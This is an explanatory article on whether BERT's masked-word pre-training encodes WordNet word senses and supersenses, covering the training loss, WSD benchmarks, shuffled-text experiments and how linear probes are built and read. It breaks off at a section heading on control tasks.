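# Does masked-word pre-training teach word senses? What linear probes of contextual embeddings show

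## Word senses, supersenses and contextual embeddings

The English word "bass" can mean a fish, the meat of that fish, a musical instrument or a man with a low singing voice. Readers pick the right meaning from the surrounding words. In 2018, researchers at Google trained a language model named BERT to guess hidden words in text, without giving it labels for the meaning of any word. For each word in a sentence, BERT computes an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that can be treated as a point in space.

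These points tend to group by meaning. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) maps the embeddings of "die" in Wikipedia sentences in two dimensions and shows separate clusters for three of its meanings. Yet in *SenseBERT*, Levine, Lenz and colleagues (2019) found that a linear classifier, which assigns labels by comparing weighted sums, put about a third of test words in the wrong broad category of meaning when it used BERT's unmodified embeddings. The map compares occurrences of one word with each other, whereas the classifier has to sort thousands of different words into one shared set of categories. For example, it has to put "bass", when it means a food, in the same category as "chocolate" and "pickles".

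### Senses, homonymy and polysemy

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Word Senses and WordNet*, a draft textbook chapter, define a word sense as "a discrete representation of one aspect of the meaning of a word". A dictionary divides the uses of a word into a numbered list, but embeddings vary continuously and have no built-in boundary between one sense and the next. Anyone who tests embeddings for word senses is therefore applying a lexicographer's discrete categories to a continuous space.

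One way lexicographers test whether two uses of a word are separate senses is to combine them in a single phrase and see whether the result sounds odd. An airline can serve breakfast or serve Philadelphia, but "Does Air France serve breakfast and Philadelphia?" sounds wrong, which suggests that "serve" has a different sense in each use.

Linguists distinguish homonymy, where a word's meanings are unrelated, from polysemy, where they are related. The financial and river meanings of "bank" are an example of homonymy, as are the fish and instrument meanings of "bass". "Bank" is also polysemous because it can refer to a financial institution or the building that houses it, and "school", "university" and "hospital" vary in the same way. Jurafsky and Martin use "polysemy" for both kinds of ambiguity, as many computational linguists do. The narrower usage is more helpful for thinking about embeddings,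 because one would expect related meanings to share many neighbouring words and unrelated meanings to have quite different ones.

### WordNet and its 45 supersenses

Most experiments on word senses in English take their list of senses from WordNet, a lexical database that groups near-synonyms into sets called synsets. Each synset has a short definition and links to others, such as the "is a kind of" link from dog to mammal. Version 3.0 contains 117,798 nouns and 11,529 verbs. The average noun has 1.23 senses and the average verb 2.16, but common words have far more. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) gives the example of the verb "run", which has over 40 senses, including separate entries for moving fast, travelling rapidly and running with the ball. People often cannot tell such senses apart.

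Supersenses are much coarser than word senses. WordNet's editors sorted its synsets into 45 files by part of speech and rough subject, and researchers later adopted the file names as categories of meaning. The WordNet manual page *lexnames(5) List of WordNet lexicographer file names and numbers* lists 26 for nouns, 15 for verbs, three for adjectives and one for adverbs. Some papers give a slightly lower total. The noun categories include noun.animal, noun.food, noun.feeling and noun.artifact, which covers man-made objects. Verbs of walking and swimming belong to verb.motion, and verbs of raining and thundering to verb.weather.

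The noun "bass" has eight senses in WordNet. The online dictionary page HyperDic's *bass* gives the category of each:

| Sense of the noun "bass" | Supersense |
| --- | --- |
| lowest part of the musical range | noun.attribute |
| lowest part in polyphonic music | noun.communication |
| lowest adult male singing voice | noun.communication |
| adult male singer with the lowest voice | noun.person |
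| lowest member of a family of instruments | noun.artifact |
| flesh of a saltwater fish | noun.food |
| flesh of a freshwater fish | noun.food |
| any of various spiny-finned fishes | noun.animal |

The eight senses of "bass" become six supersenses, and the grouping does not match the distinction between homonymy and polysemy. The fish and its flesh are closely related meanings, yet they fall into different categories, as do the singer and the singer's voice. A classifier makes a supersense error whether it labels a bass on a dinner plate as an animal or as a guitar, though most people would think the second mistake much worse.

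The categories are also uneven, because they classify only nouns and verbs by subject. All adverbs share the single category adv.all, so an adverb's supersense adds nothing to its part of speech. The three adjective categories separate relational and participial adjectives from the rest, a distinction based more on grammar than on meaning.

Despite this, Levine and colleagues chose supersenses because many sense boundaries in fine-grained inventories are arbitrary. Supersenses are also more practical, because one set of 45 labels covers the whole vocabulary. Fine senses require a separate list for every word, and many of those senses have few or no labelled examples.

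### The task and the shared data

Word sense disambiguation (WSD) is the task of choosing the sense in which a word is used in a given context. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), in *WiC is Not WSD*, state it formally. Let w be the word, c its context and S(w) the list of senses that the inventory gives for w. The system must return

s* = argmax P(s | w, c), with s ranging over S(w),

that is, the listed sense with the highest probability given the word and its context. The list S(w) does part of the work. A system that consults it cannot label "bass" as a verb of weather, however badly it handles the rest of the sentence.

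Researchers mostly train such systems on SemCor, a portion of the Brown Corpus of American English in which annotators tagged 226,036 words by hand with WordNet senses. In the SemCor sentence "You will find that avocado is unlike other fruit", for example, they tagged "fruit" as the ripened reproductive body of a seed plant, rather than as a yield or the consequence of an action. The corpus covers 33,362 different senses, a small fraction of those in WordNet.

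The standard test collection comes from *Word Sense Disambiguation* (Raganato, Camacho-Collados and Navigli, 2017). Earlier test sets used different file formats and WordNet versions, so scores from different papers were hard to compare. Raganato and colleagues converted five sets from the Senseval and SemEval competitions to WordNet 3.0 and processed them with the same software. The collection has 7,253 test words (4,300 nouns, 1,652 verbs, 955 adjectives and 346 adverbs). On average, a test word has 5.8 candidate senses, and a verb has 10.4. Levine and colleagues later replaced every fine sense in SemCor and in this collection with its supersense, and named the resulting task SemEval-SS.

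Any score on these data needs comparing with the most-frequent-sense baseline, which gives each word its most common sense in the training corpus and ignores the sentence. If "bass" were usually an instrument in SemCor, the baseline would label every "bass" an instrument, even when it meant the fish. Raganato and colleagues measured a surprisingly high 64.8 F1 for this baseline on the full suite (F1 combines precision and recall, and equals accuracy when a system answers every item). The best system in their 2017 comparison reached 69.7, so using context added about five points. The baseline is strongest on adverbs, at 80.5, and weakest on verbs, at 49.6.

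These scores are for fine senses. The same rule scores at least as well on supersenses, because a correct sense always has the correct supersense and a wrong sense sometimes does too. A supersense score in the sixties is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the context.

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados designed the Word-in-Context task (WiC) so that systems would gain no advantage by ignoring context. Each item has two sentences containing the same noun or verb, and the system must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. The correct answer is "different" for "bed" in a sentence about trash on a river bed and one about a glass of water beside a sleeper. It is "same" for "window" in a sentence about a two-hour window of clear weather and one about an expanded window for catching thieves. The dataset has 5,428 training pairs, 638 development pairs and 1,400 test pairs.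 The two answers are equally common in the test set, so guessing scores 50%.

WiC also excludes pairs whose senses lie too close together in WordNet, including pairs within one supersense. On a sample of the remaining pairs, four people agreed with the official answers 80% of the time on average. On a sample of the discarded pairs, the average was 57%, not far above guessing. This is fairly direct evidence that some of WordNet's finer distinctions mean little to ordinary readers. WiC gives neither people nor systems a list of senses, so it leaves open how fine a difference should count. Zhou and colleagues describe a pair in which both uses of "club" refer to an organised group, and the official answer is "same". A language model answered "different" because one club was social and the other was a decision-making body.

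### Static and contextual embeddings

Older methods such as word2vec produce static embeddings, which give each word form one fixed vector based on the words that tend to occur near it. The single vector for "bass" therefore mixes evidence from fishing and music. A static embedding may contain traces of several senses, but it cannot indicate which one a particular sentence uses. On WiC, static embeddings do no better than guessing because they give the target word the same vector in both sentences.

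A contextual embedding belongs to one occurrence of a word. To build one, the model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe in *BERT* first splits the text into pieces from a vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one piece, and a rare word several. Each piece starts with an input vector, which is the sum of a stored vector for the piece, one for its position in the text and one for which of two text segments it belongs to. At this stage the stored vector for "bass" is the same in a recipe and in a concert review.

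The input vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of information from all positions in the text. In "Dan cooked a bass on the grill", a sentence from Levine and colleagues, the vector at "bass" can already contain information from "cooked" and "grill" after one layer. Each later layer repeats the operation on the previous layer's output. BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, while BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

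BERT computes the vector at each position using words on both sides. OpenAI's GPT, a model of about the same size as BERT-base, used only the words to the left. Such a model could use "Dan cooked a" to compute its vector for "bass", but not the later word "grill".

Two papers on BERT's word embeddings may have measured somewhat different things, because BERT splits some words into pieces and every layer produces its own vector for each piece. Levine and colleagues trained their classifier on the output of the final layer, while Jurafsky and Martin describe summing the last four layers as common practice. When BERT split a word, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados averaged the vectors of its pieces.

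### Three meanings of "knows"

Saying that a language model "knows" word senses can mean that its vectors contain information about senses, that a linear classifier can read this information from them, or that the model uses it to make predictions. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that train classifiers on a model's internal vectors, and shows how easily researchers conflate these claims.

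Presence is the least demanding, since it requires only that some procedure, however complicated, could recover the meaning of "bass" from the vector better than chance. In information-theoretic terms, the mutual information I(z; h) between the sense z and the vector h must be greater than zero. This is easy to satisfy because the sentence itself contains enough information for a reader to identify the sense, and a network that retains much of the sentence will retain much of that information too. Belinkov cites several experiments in which classifiers extracted a significant amount of information even from networks with random weights.

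A property is readable from an embedding if the information is arranged so that a linear classifier can extract it. The classifier computes one weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each category and picks the category with the highest total, so it succeeds only if flat boundaries separate the categories reasonably well. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such a classifier as a test of whether a property is "linearly accessible". If accuracy is low, the information may be missing, or the classifier may be too simple to extract it. The score depends on both the model and the labelled examples. The supersense errors that Levine and colleagues found are evidence about how readable supersenses are, but they do not settle whether the embeddings contain the information.

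BERT uses word-sense information if the difference between its vectors for "bass" the fish and "bass" the instrument affects which words it predicts for a blank elsewhere in the sentence. A classifier's score cannot establish this, because researchers train the classifier separately, after BERT is finished, and BERT's predictions never depend on it. To test for use, researchers have to alter the vectors and check whether the predictions change.

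Results from such interventions often differ from the classifier's. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tests four models on relations between narrower and broader concepts, much like WordNet's "is a kind of" links. The broader concept was linearly readable in all four, but in one, Qwen3 14B, the directions that revealed it often had only a weak effect on the model's word predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the components of a model's vectors that a linear classifier reads from those that affect the model's true-or-false answers. Altering components that mattered only to the classifier changed the classifier's output but not the model's behaviour, though some components influenced both.

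*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also reports the opposite mismatch, in an image model that counts objects. In the model's middle layers, the vectors at the objects' positions influenced the final answer, although a linear classifier read the count from them poorly. In the last layer, a classifier read the count accurately from the vectors at those positions, but the vectors no longer affected the answer. None of these experiments tested word senses in BERT, but they suggest that word meaning could still play a part when BERT fills in a blank, even if a classifier puts a third of words in the wrong supersense.

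## What masked-word prediction rewards

Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words from books and 2.5 billion from English Wikipedia, using two tasks that a program can generate from such text automatically. In one, BERT predicted whether the second of two passages had followed the first in the original. In the other, masked-word prediction, it filled in words that had been hidden in a passage. Only masked-word prediction scores BERT on individual words, so any reward for distinguishing between senses of a word would come mainly from this task.

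### From a hidden word to a loss

The training program selects 15% of the word pieces in a passage at random. It replaces 80% of these with a special mask symbol and 10% with random pieces, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. If it selects "hairy" in "my dog is hairy", BERT's input is usually "my dog is" followed by the mask, and occasionally "my dog is apple" or the original sentence. The correct answer is "hairy" in all three cases.

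BERT then computes a vector v at the selected position, and a matrix called the readout turns v into a score for every piece in the vocabulary. The readout has one row of numbers, r_u, for each piece u. The score is the dot product of that row with the vector:

y_u = r_u · v

BERT also uses r_u as the stored input vector for u, which Levine and colleagues call weight tying. They leave out a small extra layer between the last embedding and the readout in BERT's code. Strictly speaking, v is the output of that layer, and a linear probe usually reads the embedding just before it.

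A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. For a context c,

p(u | c) = exp(y_u) / Σ exp(y_k), summing over every piece k in the vocabulary.

If w is the piece that really stood there, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p(w | c).

The loss is 1.61 if BERT gave the right answer a probability of 20%, and 0.11 if it gave 90%. Differentiating with respect to v shows how a change in the vector would change the loss:

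∂L/∂v = Σ p(u | c) r_u − r_w

Training adjusts the weights that compute v so that v moves towards the correct word's row and away from the average of all rows, with each row weighted by the probability BERT currently gives its word. The formula contains word pieces and contexts but no senses.

### One output row for all senses of a word

"Bass" has a single row in the readout, r_bass. When "bass" is the hidden word, a sentence about fishing and a sentence about a band both pull v towards that row. During training, fishing and musical contexts also pull the row towards their own vectors, so it ends up somewhere between the two.

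The pressure to separate the two meanings comes from the other words that could fill the same blank. Let q(u | c) be the proportion of the time that u really appears in context c. Averaged over those occurrences, the gradient is

Σ [p(u | c) − q(u | c)] r_u,

which is zero when BERT's probabilities match the real proportions. Masked-word prediction therefore rewards a vector for giving the right distribution of fillers.

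Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tiny language has five nouns and two equally common contexts:

| Filler | "They caught ___ in the lake" | "They played ___ in the band" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bass | 20% | 20% |
| trout | 40% | 1% |
| salmon | 38% | 1% |
| guitar | 1% | 40% |
| drums | 1% | 38% |

A perfect model gives "bass" the same probability in both contexts, so this word provides no reason to use different vectors. "Trout" and "guitar" do. The score for "trout" must exceed the score for "guitar" by ln(40/1), or 3.69, in the fishing context, and fall short of it by 3.69 in the musical one. Because scores are dot products, this means that

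(r_trout − r_guitar) · (v_fishing − v_music) = 7.38.

The two vectors must lie far apart along a particular direction, which a linear classifier needs to separate them. A model that used one vector for both contexts could at best average the two columns, which would raise its loss by about 0.46 per prediction.

Some of WordNet's categories have much more similar fillers. Attacks and robberies belong to noun.act, while accidents and fires belong to noun.event, yet news reports use all four words in much the same places. Again with invented numbers:

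| Filler | Supersense | "Police are investigating the ___" | "Four people were hurt in the ___" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| attack | noun.act | 35% | 25% |
| robbery | noun.act | 25% | 20% |
| accident | noun.event | 20% | 30% |
| fire | noun.event | 20% | 25% |

Using one vector for both contexts would now raise the loss by only about 0.012, nearly forty times less than before. Words from both categories also fit each blank, so a good vector for either blank can't specify the supersense. Other contexts do distinguish the categories. For example, people commit robberies but not accidents, so training still weakly rewards separating acts from events.

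The loss also rewards distinctions within a supersense. "Guitar" and "hammer" both belong to noun.artifact, but they fit very different blanks. Masked-word prediction groups contexts by which words are interchangeable in them. This grouping matches WordNet's well for some categories and badly for others.

### Words that BERT can see

A probe for word senses usually reads the vector at a visible word, such as "bass" in "Dan cooked a bass on the grill", rather than at a hidden word as in the examples so far. BERT's loss rarely scores these visible positions. Of all the pieces in the training text, 85% are visible and unscored, 12% are masked, 1.5% are random replacements, and only 1.5% are unchanged and scored.

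Even at these few positions, the loss mostly rewards copying. When a scored position shows "bass", BERT cannot tell whether the word is original or a random replacement. The two cases are equally common overall, but a random draw from 30,000 pieces seldom produces a word that fits. If "bass" fills the context 20% of the time, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is the original word as

0.2 / (0.2 + 1/30,000) ≈ 0.9998.

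The best prediction is thus "bass" with near certainty, whether the sentence is about fish or guitars. The tiny remaining probability should still favour "trout" in the fish sentence and "guitar" in the music sentence, but getting this right hardly changes the loss.

A visible word's meaning helps a model fill blanks elsewhere in the sentence. In "the bass needs new ___", a model that has identified "bass" as the instrument can give "strings" a high probability. Self-attention carries the information from "bass" to the blank, so the training signal at the blank also shapes the vectors at "bass". Devlin and colleagues similarly argue that their mixture of masks, random words and unchanged words makes BERT keep a contextual representation of every word, because the input does not show which ones it will have to predict.

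This argument applies better to the lower layers than to the last. In BERT-base, layer 12 can read a visible word's vector from layer 11, but no later layer reads the vectors from layer 12. If the training program did not select a word for prediction, the word's final vector plays no part in masked-word prediction. That vector may still be informative, because the final layer applies the same weights at every position, but the loss never directly rewarded it for representing the word's sense.

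An experiment on ambiguous prepositions and verbs suggests that BERT uses the senses of visible words to predict masked ones. In *Putting Words in BERT's Mouth*, Karidi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) took BERT's contextual vector for a word such as "on" in "The dinner is on Monday" and searched for an artificial input vector that would reproduce it. They then masked "Monday" and replaced the usual input for "on" with the artificial one. With the usual input, BERT's top five guesses for the blank were "fire", "offer", "sale", "Friday" and "hold". With the artificial input, all five were days of the week. Across 94 top guesses, the share that fitted the original sense rose from about 40% to 78%. The artificial vector may have carried some information about "Monday" as well as the sense of "on", because BERT had computed the original vector with "Monday" unmasked.

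The difference between masked and visible words also measurably lowers performance. Devlin and colleagues trained a version of BERT with every selected word replaced by the mask, and tested it on finding names of people, places and organisations. With frozen embeddings, it scored 94.0, compared with 94.9 for the usual mixture. After fine-tuning, which lets the model adapt to visible words, the gap narrowed, with scores of 94.9 and 95.4. The mixture seems to reduce the mismatch, though finding names is a different task from telling senses apart.

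### Losing and recovering the word

If training rewards the last layer for naming a word, the information in a word's vector should change from layer to layer. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tracked this change in six-layer networks trained on translation, next-word prediction and masked-word prediction, using the same data and starting weights for each task. They collected vectors for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent word pieces, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and estimated how much a vector's cluster revealed about its word piece.

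In the next-word model, information about the current word fell steadily from layer to layer as the vector came to represent the word that would follow. In the masked-word model, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers. Voita and colleagues call the fall context encoding and the recovery token reconstruction. A second method, which checked whether a vector's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave a very similar curve. The influence of the immediately neighbouring words peaked at the second layer, and grammatical categories became less prominent near the top as information about the word's identity recovered.

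Token reconstruction could both help and hinder a probe that reads the last layer. Many words have only one supersense ("sword" is always noun.artifact), so a vector that clearly identifies such a word also identifies its category. For "bass", however, reconstruction pulls the vectors for the fish and the instrument back towards one shared row. This is a reason to expect the senses of ambiguous words to be easier to read somewhat below the top layer. It is still a prediction, because Voita and colleagues did not measure senses and their networks had half as many layers as BERT-base. It could also fail if the word's identity returns along some directions in the vector while its sense remains readable along others.

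### Are contexts enough to recover meaning?

Levine and colleagues argue that a word form is only a surrogate for its meaning, and that training on word forms leaves BERT with "the implicit task of disambiguating word meanings". They give the examples "This bass is delicious", "This chocolate is delicious" and "This pickle is delicious". Masking the noun makes all three the same input, but with different correct answers. The answers are all foods, but BERT's training objective does not reward predicting the category of food, so Levine and colleagues added a supersense loss to SenseBERT.

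The same example can support the opposite view. The model has to use one vector to give high probabilities to "bass", "chocolate" and "pickle", and a vector that does so represents something close to food. The distributional hypothesis in linguistics is that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. On this view, a model that predicts words well enough will recover categories of meaning without labels.

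Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, give this view a mathematical form for models that predict the next word. They consider a table with a row for each word and a column for each context, containing a 1 where the word ever follows the context and a 0 elsewhere. After subtracting each column's average, they use singular value decomposition to break the table into independent patterns, ranked by how much of the table each accounts for. Under their assumptions, a fully trained model arranges its word and context vectors approximately according to these patterns, although it never builds the table.

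In their example sentences, which take the form "The organism that grows roots is...", the strongest pattern separated plants from animals, and the next separated mammals from other animals. Their theory also predicts that a model learns stronger patterns sooner, in time proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the pattern's strength. A small two-layer network followed this order, separating animals from plants by its 20th pass through the data and learning finer properties between the 40th and the 200th.

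Masked-word prediction also matches words to contexts, so a similar account plausibly applies to BERT. But the result assumes that vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has words, whereas BERT-base has 768 dimensions for about 30,000 word pieces. The prediction about learning time also relies on a simpler loss than cross-entropy. When Zhao and Thrampoulidis applied the method to samples of real text with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, individual patterns were hard to interpret. Combinations of five to seven patterns gave clearer groups, but these were mostly grammatical, such as past-tense verbs and prepositions. The embeddings of GPT-2, a larger model trained on far more varied text, gave more groups based on meaning.

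The two sides therefore disagree mainly about which categories prediction produces, and less about whether it produces any. The strongest patterns in a table of contexts might reflect grammar or topic, and WordNet's 45 categories may not be among them. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also give each word form a single vector, as BERT's readout does. In their account, as in the toy example, the two meanings of "bass" can therefore be distinguished only by the vectors for contexts.

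### How much comes from co-occurrence

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much of a context the model needs. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, they pre-trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on sentences whose words they had shuffled. The model could still learn that "bass" appears in sentences with "guitar" and "trout", but not much about who did what to whom. After fine-tuning on normal sentences, its accuracy on a range of language tasks averaged only 3.3 points below that of a model pre-trained on normal text. They also trained a control model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, so it could not learn which words occur together. It scored 18 points below the normal model.

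The shuffled model also did about as well as the normal model in some evaluations that kept the pre-trained weights frozen. A classifier reading the shuffled model's embeddings identified the tense of a sentence's main verb 87.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the normal model and 68.5% for the control. Sinha and colleagues conclude that masked-word models succeed largely by learning which words occur together. They describe BERT as word2vec with a few changes: word pieces, a whole sentence as context, self-attention in place of a simple dot product, and much more data and computing power.

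None of their tasks asked about word senses, but Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, later tested the same models on WiC, the task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences:

| Pre-training | WiC accuracy after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- |
| Normal text | 67.4% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 63.0% |
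| Words shuffled across the whole corpus | 57.3% |
| Normal text, but no information about position | 55.4% |

Guessing scores 50%, so the model trained on shuffled sentences kept about three-quarters of the normal model's advantage over chance. Knowing which words share a sentence seems to provide much of what WiC requires. This would make sense if a nearby "guitar" or "lake" is often enough to settle the meaning of "bass". The remaining gap may come from cases that depend on a word's grammatical role.

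Shuffling still left some information about word order. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the pieces of a rare word stayed together, and short sentences often kept some of their original word pairs. Ravishankar and colleagues found that a linear classifier could often use the shuffled model's embeddings to identify which of two words came first. The 63.0% is therefore probably somewhat higher than co-occurrence alone would produce.

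### Comparing masked-word prediction with other objectives

Replacing masked-word prediction with other objectives can also help show what it contributes. In *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, Alajrami and Aletras (2022) trained BERT-base with five objectives on the same text. One model predicted masked words. The other four detected shuffled and random words, predicted only the first letter of a hidden word, predicted a number from 0 to 4 calculated from the hidden word's letters, or predicted random labels.

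On nine tests of linguistic properties, the models often scored within a few points of each other, except for the one trained on random labels. The model trained on letter sums identified tense about as accurately as the masked-word model (88.7% and 88.5%). Alajrami and Aletras suggest that the data and the size of the model matter more than the objective. Predicting a first letter also rewards a model for learning which words fit a blank, which makes the result less surprising. For example, a blank that fits "trout" and "salmon" has different likely first letters from one that fits "guitar" and "drums".

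Scores were less even on the test closest to word meaning, which was to detect whether a noun or verb in the sentence had been replaced with another. The masked-word model scored 61.7%, the word-detection model 59.6%, the first-letter model 56.5%, the letter-sum model 54.0% and the random-label model 50.4%, about the same as guessing. Models did better the more their objective depended on whole words. All nine tests used one vector for the entire sentence and a non-linear classifier, so they are only indirect evidence about what a linear probe could read from the vector at "bass".

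Later comparisons have mostly set masked-word prediction against next-word prediction. For *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained 38 models with between 210 million and one billion parameters on the same text. After fine-tuning, masked-word models were generally better, especially at answering questions about a passage. Next-word models matched or beat them at labelling individual words, where the labels were mainly types of names. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that recognising names requires relatively little information from both sides of a word. Word sense disambiguation also labels individual words, but it may depend more on context.

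With the same amount of computation, next-word training followed by masked-word training worked better than masked-word training alone. But *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that switched to the opposite objective still lagged behind those trained on it from the start, even after 50 billion more tokens. It adds that none of the earlier studies it reviews had analysed why switching sometimes helps.

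## How a linear probe works and what its score means

Comparing training objectives gives only indirect evidence about the vectors a model produces. To examine the vectors themselves, researchers usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as a supersense, from a word's vector.

### From a vector to a label

To probe BERT for supersenses, a researcher runs the finished model on labelled sentences, such as those in SemCor, and saves the vector h at each labelled word. BERT's weights stay fixed throughout. The researcher then trains a classifier on the saved vectors. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, the classifier computes

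p(z | h) = softmax(Ah + b),

where A has one row of weights for each category and b has one constant for each. The score for category k is a_k · h + b_k. BERT predicts hidden words in much the same way, so the probe resembles a second readout with 45 rows for supersenses instead of about 30,000 for word pieces.

Training changes only A and b. For each labelled word, it moves the correct category's row of A towards h and the other rows away from h, which lowers the cross-entropy loss. The researcher then tests the probe on new text and usually reports the percentage of words it labels correctly.

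For BERT-base and 45 supersenses, A contains 45 × 768 = 34,560 weights. With the 45 constants, the probe has 34,605 parameters, compared with about 110 million in BERT-base. SemCor has six to seven labelled words for each probe parameter. A probe of the same form for SemCor's 33,362 fine senses would need about 25.7 million parameters, or more than a hundred for each labelled word, which is another practical reason to probe for supersenses.

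### A worked example

Suppose that BERT's vectors had only two numbers, and that the vector for "trout" in "We ate grilled trout" was h = (1, 2). With invented weights for three supersenses and all constants set to zero, the probe gives these results:

| Supersense | Weights | Score | Probability among all three | Probability among food and animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| noun.food | (0.5, 0.9) | 0.5 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3 | 33% | 52% |
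| noun.artifact | (1.2, 0.6) | 1.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4 | 37% | excluded |
| noun.animal | (0.2, 1.0) | 0.2 × 1 + 1.0 × 2 = 2.2 | 30% | 48% |

When the probe can choose any label, it labels "trout" as noun.artifact, a man-made object. WordNet lists only food and animal senses for the noun "trout", so limiting the probe to WordNet's senses rules out noun.artifact, and the probe correctly chooses noun.food.

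If this sentence were in the training set, one training step with a step size of 0.1 would raise the food score to 2.63 and lower the artifact score to 2.22, which corrects the mistake. But all words share the same rows, so the step also raises the food score of other vectors that point in a similar direction, perhaps including the vector for a live trout in a river. Training has to find one set of rows that works for thousands of words.

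### Open choice and the candidate filter

In an open choice, the probe picks from all 45 supersenses. A candidate filter limits it to those listed for the word. The two rules make some words much easier than others:

| Word | Options in an open choice | Options with a filter | Accuracy of random guessing with a filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sword" | 45 | 1 | 100% |
| "trout" | 45 | 2 | 50% |
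| "bass" (noun) | 45 | 6 | 17% |

Random guessing in an open choice would be right about 2% of the time for any of these words.

Open accuracy measures how well flat boundaries sort all the words in a text into shared categories, while filtered accuracy measures how well the vector helps to choose among one word's own meanings. Filtered accuracy also includes words with only one possible supersense, such as "sword", for which the filter guarantees a correct answer even if the vector is random noise. A filtered score is therefore most informative when researchers report words with several possible supersenses separately.

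Adding a filter can raise a trained probe's accuracy but never lower it. If the correct category has the highest score among all 45, it also has the highest score among those listed for the word. The increase in accuracy is the share of cases in which the probe gave its highest score to a category the word can't have, but scored the correct one above the word's other possible categories. The probe made this error with "trout". A filter can't correct a probe that confuses a cooked trout with a live one, because both categories are possible for the word.

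One reason that an open choice is hard for a linear probe is that it adds up evidence. As a rough approximation, suppose that a vector is the sum of a part w for the word and a part c for the context. The score for category k is then

a_k · h = a_k · w + a_k · c.

If a vector is the sum of a word part and a context part, a context that mentions a grill adds the same amount to the food scores of "bass" and "fork". The probe can label both correctly only if the word part outweighs the context for "fork" but is small enough for the context to determine the label for "bass". A filter avoids this problem for "fork" by ruling out the food label from the start. BERT's layers combine words and contexts in more complicated ways than addition, so part of the problem may already be solved in its vectors.

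Researchers can also apply the filter during training, so that the loss compares only a word's listed categories. Training then does nothing to push the artifact score for "trout" below the food score. If the probe were tested with a free choice among all categories, it would make many errors that ordinary training might have prevented.

### Choices that move the score

A probe's score depends on which of BERT's layers it takes as input. *Breaking Down Word Semantics from Pre-trained Language Models through Layer-wise Dimension Selection* (2023) notes that different layers contain different kinds of information. Researchers commonly add up the vectors from the last four layers, which makes a linear probe use the same weights for all four. Concatenating the vectors instead would let the probe weight each layer separately, but it would then need 138,285 parameters.

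Small differences between layers can be due to chance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) probed ELMo, a language model that uses recurrent networks instead of BERT's self-attention. With one random starting point, a probe for parts of speech scored 97.48% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 97.31% on its second. With another, it scored 97.38% on the first and 97.48% on the second. Their probe had two hidden layers. The starting point matters much less for a linear probe because its loss has no separate local minima, but sampling error remains. On the standard set of 7,253 test words, an accuracy of 67% has a margin of error of about one percentage point in either direction.

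In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues averaged the vectors of a word's pieces when BERT split the word. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as scoring each piece separately and averaging the scores. A piece that reveals little about the word's meaning can therefore dilute the score from a more informative piece.

The amount of training data affects rare categories most, because a probe trained on only a few examples of a supersense will estimate its row poorly. More data also covers more individual words. If "trout" appeared in training, the probe may have learned its usual label. Otherwise, the probe can still label it correctly if the vector for "trout" lies near those for "salmon" and "cod". Testing on words that never occurred in training would measure this kind of generalisation more directly.

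Some classifiers can't handle words that are missing from their training data. One classifier in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* compared each vector with the average vector for each sense of the word. For missing words, it chose the word's most common sense. That answer counts towards the score, but it comes from a frequency table, not from BERT.

### Recognising the word instead of its meaning

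A probe can also score well by recognising the word and ignoring its context. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label "walk" as a verb wherever it appears. Similarly, a supersense probe could learn that "sword" is an artifact. If it also learned the most common label of each ambiguous word, it would match the most-frequent-sense baseline on the words in its training data without distinguishing any senses.

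This shortcut works well for parts of speech. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remains after a probe is given the word's vector. In English, the initial uncertainty was 3.61 bits per word. A static embedding, which ignores the sentence, reduced it to 0.39 bits, and a multilingual version of BERT reduced it to 0.23. Context therefore removed only about 4% of the initial uncertainty.

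Masking a word gives another estimate of how much a probe relies on the word itself. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, trained linear probes on BERT's vectors at visible words and at masked ones. Accuracy on detailed part-of-speech tags fell from 89.5% to 78.3% when the word was masked. Accuracy at detecting the start of a phrase hardly changed (85.1% visible, 85.5% masked), presumably because it depends more on the surrounding words. The same comparison would help to show how much supersense probes rely on the word.

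### Control tasks and selectivity

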